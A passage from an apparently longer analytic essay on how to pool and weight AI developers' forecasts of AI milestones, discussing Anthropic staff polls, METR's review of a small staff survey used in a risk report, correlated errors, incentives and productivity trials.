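The question covered eight tasks, from writing routine emails to making a Nobel-level scientific discovery. As in ESPAI, it was about feasibility, not adoption. Respondents said when AI would be able to do each task as well as a skilled professional. This standard is a little odd for the hardest task, because most skilled scientists never make a Nobel-level discovery.

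Sacher and colleagues left out "don't know" answers, which makes the gap look smaller. Their 39% refers only to adults with an opinion. If 12–21% of the adults had no opinion on this question, about 31–34% of all those asked said they expected such a discovery to be possible by 2030.

If more than 43% of the staff replied, the share among all staff would be above 39% even if everyone who ignored the poll would have said no. In that case, the share would be 91% multiplied by the response rate. But even a perfect response rate wouldn't correct for who takes a job at Anthropic, because people who expect little from AI probably don't apply.

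Opinion outside the company may also be moving. When the polling firm repeated the survey with 7,613 US adults in late September, the share expecting a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 had risen from 39% to 44%. According to Todd, AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem that month, but the timing doesn't show that the news caused the rise. The staff poll came before both that result and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

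### A share of staff is not a probability

The 91% is the share of staff who expect a Nobel-level discovery, not the chance they give it. The two can differ widely, as with LEAP's question about the share of votes for rapid progress. If all 1,334 people thought the discovery was 55% likely by 2030, all of them might say they expected it.

If "expect" means a probability of at least 50%, the median respondent's 50% date is 2030 or earlier. But the average probability among staff could be anywhere from about 46% (if those who said yes were at 50% and everyone else at zero) to about 96% (if those who said yes were certain and everyone else was just below 50%). For US adults with an opinion, the same calculation gives a range from about 20% to 70%.

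Staff very likely give the discovery a higher average probability than the public does, although the shares alone don't prove this because the two ranges overlap. When asked how much of their own work AI would be able to do by 2030, staff answered 75% on average, while employed US adults answered 28%.

To build a cumulative curve for developers, Anthropic would have to ask them for probabilities at several dates, or for dates at several given probabilities. A single yes-or-no threshold question gives at most a bound on one point of each person's curve.

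### Sixteen people and a junior researcher

Anthropic has also run tiny polls asking staff whether its latest model could replace a junior colleague, and it used one of them to help decide how dangerous a model was. By February 2026, its models had become too capable for most of its tests of autonomous work, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to assess whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research.

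According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the survey's key question was whether, within three months, the model could be a drop-in replacement for an "L4", the company's grade for an entry-level researcher. Respondents were to allow for modest improvements to tools and scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it carry out long tasks. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

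Eleven people chose that answer, and Anthropic then sent direct messages to the five who didn't. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model explains that these five had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or became more pessimistic on reflection. In its risk report, the company concluded that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. According to METR, one of the five never answered the question directly, so the accurate result was that fifteen people put the chance below 50% and one gave no clear answer.

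This procedure counts the people on either side of a threshold, rather than pooling their probabilities, and then checks only the high answers. Checking for misunderstandings is sensible, but some of the other eleven may also have misread the question, and a clarifying conversation might have raised their estimates. Following up only the high answers can only lower the number above the threshold. METR treats this as a minor problem and saw no sign that Anthropic had pressed anyone, though it had only summaries of the conversations.

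The wide bottom category is a more serious problem. Fifteen people who each see a 1% chance would give the same result as fifteen who each see a 45% chance. That difference matters if the poll is meant to show that a danger is very unlikely. METR recommends adding an option such as "<1%", or letting people enter any percentage. If people entered percentages, the poll would become a fixed-years question with a single date, three months ahead, and Anthropic could average the answers in the usual way.

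The wording may have lowered the answers too. Respondents read at the top of the survey that it was one of the company's main inputs for deciding whether the model needed a higher safety level. The key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months.

Even without these problems, 16 answers are too few for a precise estimate. The original five out of 16 is 31%, but if the 16 had been a random sample from a large research staff, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 59%. METR also doubts that people can judge AI's effect on their own work, citing its experience with randomized trials. In one, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower.

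METR said the evidence in Anthropic's report was inadequate, but still agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research by this model was very low. It based that judgment on its own measurements and on months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated a dangerous field.

### Keeping the milestones apart

The staff polls and ESPAI measure expectations about four different things.

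| Survey | What AI must be able to do | Form of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 16 staff, early 2026 | Replace an entry-level researcher at the company | Above or below 50% within three months |
| Anthropic, 1,334 staff, August 2026 | Make a Nobel-level discovery | By 2030 or not |
| ESPAI 2023, HLMI | Do every task better and more cheaply than people | Three points on a cumulative curve |
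| ESPAI 2023, AI researcher | Do the whole occupation better and more cheaply than people | Three points on a cumulative curve |

The staff's 2030 and ESPAI's 2047 are forecasts for different milestones, so the gap between them doesn't show that developers expect HLMI 17 years sooner. A system could make a Nobel-level discovery in chemistry and still be unable to wire a house, while HLMI requires both abilities. An entry-level researcher at one company is also much easier to replace than every AI researcher, including the best ones.

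The two Anthropic polls don't show a trend either, because they asked different questions. Sacher and colleagues found that in August more than half of the staff thought that by 2030 AI could handle at least 80% of their current work. That is compatible with the answers from early 2026, because AI could do 80% of a job in four years without being able to take over the whole job in three months. Anthropic would have to repeat the same question to show whether opinion inside the company changed during the year.

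In the 2023 ESPAI, when the FAOL group named an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, "computer and mathematical" jobs were the most common category, with 91 answers, compared with 56 for healthcare practitioners and 49 for managers. AI researchers thus often picked work like their own as the hardest to automate, while Anthropic's staff three years later expected AI to be capable of three-quarters of their own work by 2030. Much of this contrast could come from the progress made between 2023 and 2026, or from the difference between three-quarters of a job and all of it. Asking academics and developers the HLMI question in the same month would separate the effect of the employer from these two factors.

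## Whether pooling works for developers

If 500 developers at one company answered the HLMI question, a survey team could combine their curves the same way ESPAI's team does, but the result might not deserve the same trust. Averaging works best when people make different mistakes, report what they believe and have no control over the outcome. Developers at one company share much of their information, have money and careers at stake, and are building what they would be forecasting. However, they have also seen models that nobody outside the company has seen, which might make up for these problems.

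### Five hundred colleagues

Averaging reduces error because dates that are too early offset dates that are too late. *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (2014) gives the classic conditions for this as largely unbiased and independent judgments, and notes that a crowd can do worse once its members see each other's predictions. Colleagues also look at the same internal test results and probably hear the same explanations of them, so a misleading result can push all their dates in the same direction.

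If every person's error has variance σ², and any two people's errors have correlation *r*, the average of *n* people's errors has variance σ² × [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*] / *n*. The average of *m* independent errors has variance σ² / *m*. Setting the two equal gives the same formula that applies to correlated benchmark errors, here for the effective number of independent respondents:

*m* = *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]

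With *n* = 500 and *r* = 0.2, this is 500 / 100.8, or about 5.

| Correlation *r* | 16 colleagues | 500 colleagues | 5,000 colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 500 | 5,000 |
| 0.01 | 14 | 83 | 98 |
| 0.05 | 9 | 19 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The effective number of independent respondents can never exceed 1/*r*, however many people answer. At *r* = 0.2, a company that polled 500 people instead of 16 would gain the equivalent of about one more independent respondent. Treating the 500 as independent would also make the average seem about ten times more precise than it is.

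The 0.2 is only an illustration, because nobody seems to have measured *r* for developers' forecasts. To estimate it, a survey team would need the same developers' forecasts on many questions whose answers are now known. Their HLMI forecasts can't be scored yet. Close agreement among colleagues isn't enough either, because they may agree after all seeing strong evidence or after all misreading it.

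The nearest evidence comes from prediction markets at Google, where staff bet on future events. Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2008), in *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows*, found strong correlations between the trades of people who sat within a few feet of each other. Google (2008) added that the correlation began shortly after people became neighbors, according to records of past office moves. Two people who bet on the same office rumor will both lose if it is wrong, though similar trades don't necessarily mean similar errors.

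AI may now have a similar effect. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) describes AI-assisted forecasting as a new kind of social influence, in which many people privately consult the same source. Developers who ask their company's model when HLMI will arrive could all pick up its mistakes without discussing the question with each other.

Correlated errors don't make developers worse forecasters than outsiders. To use invented values for the errors and correlations, if each developer's date is typically off by 4 years and *r* is 0.2, the average of 500 developers' dates is typically off by 1.8 years. If each outsider's date is typically off by 10 years and *r* is 0.05, the average of 500 outsiders' dates is typically off by 2.3 years. Correlation limits how much the 500th developer improves the average, but the first few may still know more than anybody else.

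### Reasons to shade an answer

Developers who are paid partly in shares gain if investors expect powerful AI soon. That gives them a reason to exaggerate in a public interview, but a single anonymous survey answer won't move a share price. Owning shares is more likely to affect what they believe. Cowgill and colleagues found that Google's staff markets were too optimistic, especially on days when the company's stock was rising, and that new employees tended to be on the optimistic side. A rising share price is weak evidence about most of the things people bet on, so mood probably contributed.

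Loyalty could bias an answer in either direction, depending on the question. Someone proud of the company may give an early date for AI that cures diseases but hesitate to say that the current model has crossed a danger threshold that would delay its release.

Confidentiality can distort a developer's answer even when the developer doesn't mean to mislead. Someone who has seen a strong unreleased model may feel obliged to answer as if they hadn't, or may choose a number close to their company's public position. Public statements can leave out a lot. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of an Anthropic report from August 2026. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had "not yet" sped up research by a factor of 2. In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. It thought this was more likely too high than too low, but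 considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR, which read both versions, calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. The public wording matched the central estimate but left out most of the uncertainty, and in a pooled forecast the uncertainty matters as much as the central date.

Some developers also want to warn people. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The statement contains no dates or probabilities. A signatory who thinks governments move slowly has a reason to name an early date, but people may also sign because they expect fast progress, so a signature doesn't show that anyone exaggerates.

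Loyalty and the wish to warn might offset each other in a large sample, but they are unlikely to do so exactly. The balance could also change from year to year as companies hire, share prices move and new laws come up for debate. If it did, changes in the pooled date would partly reflect changes in motives.

Anonymity removes some of these pressures. Anthropic could not have sent direct messages to the five people whose answers stood out in its 16-person poll if it hadn't known who they were. An outside organization could give each developer a code and keep the list of names, which would let it follow each person's forecasts over time without showing managers individual answers. But anonymity doesn't correct sincere overoptimism, and it offers little protection in a team of ten, where job title and seniority may be enough to identify someone.

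Scored questions with short deadlines deal better with overoptimism. Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2015), in *Corporate Prediction Markets*, found that staff markets at Google, Ford and an unnamed materials company improved on the forecasts of the companies' own experts, cutting squared error by up to 25%. The markets did this despite several reasons to expect them to do badly, including weak incentives and traders with biases or ulterior motives. Most of the biases shrank over time, as experienced and previously successful traders bet against them and less skilled traders left.

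It is fairly encouraging that pooling helped even among colleagues in one company, whose errors are surely correlated. But scoring affects only the answers to questions that resolve in time to be scored. A developer can forecast next quarter's benchmark results carefully and still answer the question about 2035 in a way meant to influence others.

### When the forecast is also a plan

In September 2026, OpenAI said it was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The date is a target, because OpenAI can assign staff and computing power to meeting it. It is also a forecast, because a company is unlikely to choose a date it thinks impossible. If a survey asked 500 OpenAI employees when AI will be able to do their jobs, many might repeat March 2028. The pooled forecast would then look very confident, even though many of the answers came from the same management decision.

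A published target can also change what happens. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* gives the example of Moore's law, which began as Gordon Moore's observation about the progress of computer chips. The chip industry came to plan around it, and Moore called it more or less self-fulfilling, because every company knew it would fall behind if it didn't keep to the predicted pace. The forecast was accurate partly because companies spent heavily to keep up with it.

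Google employees were more over-optimistic about matters under their control, such as whether a project would be completed on time, according to an extract from the Google study in Inkling Markets (2008). Developers' forecasts may therefore need more time added when they are about their own company's milestones than when they are about a rival's.

Developers can also choose to slow down, and outsiders can make them. A developer who expects a pause will give a later date than a colleague who doesn't, even if they agree completely about the technology. Surveyors can separate the two beliefs by asking for the chance of a deliberate slowdown, and then for the chance of reaching the milestone with and without one. The overall probability is

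P(by *t*) = P(no slowdown) × P(by *t*, given no slowdown) + P(slowdown) × P(by *t*, given a slowdown)

The table shows two invented developers who both give a 46% chance that their company will have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of no slowdown | 90% | 50% |
| Chance by March 2028, given no slowdown | 50% | 80% |
| Chance by March 2028, given a slowdown | 10% | 12% |
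| Overall chance by March 2028 | 46% | 46% |

For B, the calculation is 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 12% = 46%. An ordinary survey would record the same forecast for both, although B is far more confident than A in the technology and far less confident that companies will be free to build it.

The question needs a clear definition of "slowdown", such as a binding limit on training that lasts at least six months. ESPAI's HLMI question assumes only that science continues without "major negative disruption", and respondents could reasonably disagree about whether an international pause would count as one. Specifying an assumed level of effort would also help, because a company can bring a date forward by doubling its spending.

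Forecasts that are conditional on no slowdown can understate how fast the technology could advance. Companies and governments are more likely to slow AI down if it is advancing quickly, so slow progress is overrepresented among the futures without a slowdown. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that the technology could reach the milestone by 2028 if nobody interfered. The developer also expects a slowdown with 60% probability if progress is that fast, and with 10% probability if it isn't. The chance of no slowdown is then 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 90% = 65%. The chance of reaching the milestone, given no slowdown, is (0.5 × 40%)/65%, or about 31%, which is well below the developer's 50% estimate for the technology itself.

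To get the 50%, surveyors would have to ask what would happen if everyone had agreed in advance not to slow down, whatever the results. Few surveyors would want to explain this difference to respondents, but a one-sentence version of the question may be worth testing. Nobody could score either version if a slowdown happened.

### What only developers can see

The best argument for asking developers is that outsiders see AI progress late. Companies test and use models for some time before releasing them, and some of the most useful evidence never becomes public. METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, looking at internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. It found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the previous pace, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). The estimate ranges from 1.1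 to 2.9 times depending on the method used to analyze the benchmarks, and including other companies' models lowers it to 1.4.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI), Mowshowitz (2026) argues that internal results from unreleased models make it hard to maintain that progress jumped once in 2026 and otherwise continued at the same rate, as public models alone could suggest. Mowshowitz adds that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 times six weeks before METR's report.

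If METR's figure is about right, the insiders were closer in this case, and the outsiders underestimated the current pace of AI progress. These are not estimates of an arrival date, but anyone who projects progress forward has to start from the current pace.

How much this helps depends on how far ahead developers are forecasting. If a company's best internal model is six months ahead of its public one, its developers have six extra months of data. That is a large advantage in forecasting next year's test scores, but a small one in forecasting a date twenty years away. Developers also learn little from the extra data about the physical work that HLMI includes.

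METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that even with access to this evidence, both METR and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to put it together. This slightly favors pooling, because colleagues who interpret the same results differently should have less correlated errors than colleagues who all accept one interpretation.

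### Judging one's own speed

Developers' forecasts also depend on how much they think AI speeds up their own work. Someone who believes AI has tripled their team's output will probably expect the next model sooner. The best-known test of such judgments is METR's trial, in which developers wrongly believed that AI had sped them up, but they worked on open-source software rather than on building AI.

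*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a METR study of 16 experienced software developers. The developers worked on 246 tasks in mature projects they had known for an average of five years. METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI, and for those they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Beforehand, the developers expected AI to reduce the time they needed by 24%. It increased the time by 19%, so tasks with AI took about 1.57 times as long as they had predicted (1.19 / 0.76).

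Averaging 16 forecasts didn't help, because the errors were mostly in the same direction. One of the trial's authors wrote, in a comment that Simon Willison reproduced on his blog, that outside expert forecasters were also "dramatically over-optimistic", even when they knew how much experience the developers had with AI. The trial is therefore evidence that people in general misjudge AI's effect on productivity, not that insiders misjudge it more than outsiders.

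METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original software developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. The results point to a speedup (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*).

| Group | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returning software developers, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
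| New software developers, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later intervals include zero, and METR considers the data only very weak evidence about the size of the effect. By then, many software developers refused to do half of their work without AI, even for $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One described avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. The trial was therefore missing many of the people and tasks that gained the most, so the true speedup was probably larger. Surveys have the same selection problem when people don't reply.

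METR's latest design avoids part of the problem by giving everybody the same task. Its pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), compared people using Claude Fable 5 with people using the older Opus 4.6. Participants had eight hours to speed up a program for fine-tuning a model. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. The pilot covers a single task and compares two AI models, so it doesn't measure how much time either saves compared with working without AI. But the task is much closer to what developers do than fixing issues in an old open-source project.

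In an internal Anthropic survey in March 2026, the median respondent reported four times as much output with AI. Kwa (2026) estimated the gain in another way, using assumptions that not all of Kwa's colleagues at METR accept. Anthropic's contributors were adding eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. If coding took half of a researcher's time before AI, and AI helped with nothing else, a standard economic model gives a gain in output of 8^0.5, or about 2.8 times. Kwa lowered this to about 2.5 to allow for AI speeding up unimportant code the most.

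The two figures may be compatible, because the staff could count help with writing and planning as well as code. But the 4 is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account. Kwa cites Greenblatt's rule of thumb that overall research speed grows with researchers' output to the power 0.55 if computing power stays the same. By that rule, four times the output would make progress about 2.1 times as fast, and 2.5 times the output would make it about 1.7 times as fast. In April 2026, Anthropic described the acceleration as "well short of" a doubling. So either the typical employee overestimated, or the rule of thumb is inaccurate.

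The wording of survey questions may explain part of the overestimate. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers and found that the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the question. These figures may differ because people use AI for many tasks they wouldn't otherwise have bothered with, such as building an elaborate dashboard for a small project. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. They may have learned from the 2025 trial to distrust their impressions, or they may have overcorrected.

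The trial's results apply only partly to pooled forecasts of arrival dates. It tested judgments about work that developers had finished or were about to start, made by people with only moderate experience with AI, using tools that are now old. The developers overestimated how much AI could do for them, whereas most forecasters in recent years have underestimated how fast AI would improve. One person can easily make both mistakes. The trial gives good reason to doubt a developer who reasons "AI has already made us four times faster, so HLMI is close", but not one who has seen a strong unreleased model and expects the public trend to jump.

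### Keeping developers apart, or weighting them

A survey team with forecasts from developers could report them separately, give each company equal weight, or weight people by their past accuracy.

| Remedy | Data it needs | Do the data exist? |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting developers separately | Cumulative curves for the same milestone from developers and others, with each person's employer | Not in a usable form: ESPAI underrepresents industry, and Anthropic's published polls asked mostly about single thresholds |
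| One weight per company | The same curves from several companies | Apparently not |
| Weights by past accuracy | Long-range curves and a good number of scored forecasts from the same people | Partly for LEAP's panel, but apparently not for developers as a group |

Reporting developers' forecasts separately is the simplest remedy, and the only one that needs no assumption about who is right. It also prevents changes in the mix of respondents from affecting the main result. If developers average 70% for some year and academics average 40%, increasing the share of developers in a survey from a tenth to a third would raise the pooled probability from 43% to 50%, even if nobody changed their mind. But separate reporting doesn't correct any errors in the forecasts, and readers still have to decide which group's forecasts to believe.

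Weighting companies equally accounts for the correlation between colleagues. Suppose 900 people at one company average 70% and 100 people at another average 40%. Counting everyone equally gives 67%, and counting the companies equally gives 55%. If *r* = 0.2 inside each company and there is no correlation between companies, the two groups are equivalent to 5.0 and 4.8 independent forecasters, so nearly equal weights are right. If *r* were only 0.01, they would be equivalent to 90 and 50, and the larger company should get almost twice the weight. Without a measurement of *r*, equal weights are a reasonable guess.

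Surveying people at several companies also helps more than surveying more people at one. Under the same assumptions, 100 people at each of five companies are equivalent to about 24 independent respondents, while 500 people at a single company are equivalent to about 5. The real gain would be smaller, because developers change employers, read each other's papers and follow the same public debates. A correlation of 0.05 between people at different companies would reduce the 24 to about 12.

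The most ambitious remedy is to weight experts by their past accuracy. In Roger Cooke's method for expert panels, each expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for each of a set of questions whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. If the expert is calibrated, about 5% of the answers should fall below the 5th percentile, 45% in each of the two middle ranges and 5% above the 95th percentile. The calibration score *C* is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would miss this pattern by at least as much as this expert did. The expert's weight is *C* multiplied by a measure of how narrow their ranges are, or zero if *C* is below a chosen cutoff.

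For example, suppose one developer has ten answers split evenly between the two middle ranges, which gives a *C* of about 0.55. Another has three answers in each middle range and four above the 95th percentile, because AI did better than expected, which gives a *C* of about 0.008. The first developer gets dozens of times the weight of the second, unless the second's ranges are far narrower. A cutoff of 0.05 for *C* would exclude the second developer.

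Ten questions about AI benchmarks may be too few to justify taking away all of the second developer's influence. Cooke's test treats the questions as independent, but benchmark scores tend to rise together, so one surprise might be enough to produce that result. The questions would have to cover subjects that don't move together, such as revenue, robotics, hiring and research results. Even then, nobody has shown that skill at short-range questions carries over to forecasting a date decades away. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* finds no empirical basis for weighting expertise in AI against expertise in forecasting.

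LEAP is closest to having the data. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to identify the panelists who were most accurate on questions like the one about difficult programming tasks, then look at their views on other topics. AI companies may be able to do something similar without a new survey. According to Mowshowitz, the internal data that Anthropic showed METR included forecasts of a future model's results. If Anthropic recorded who made each forecast, it could score them all after training the model.
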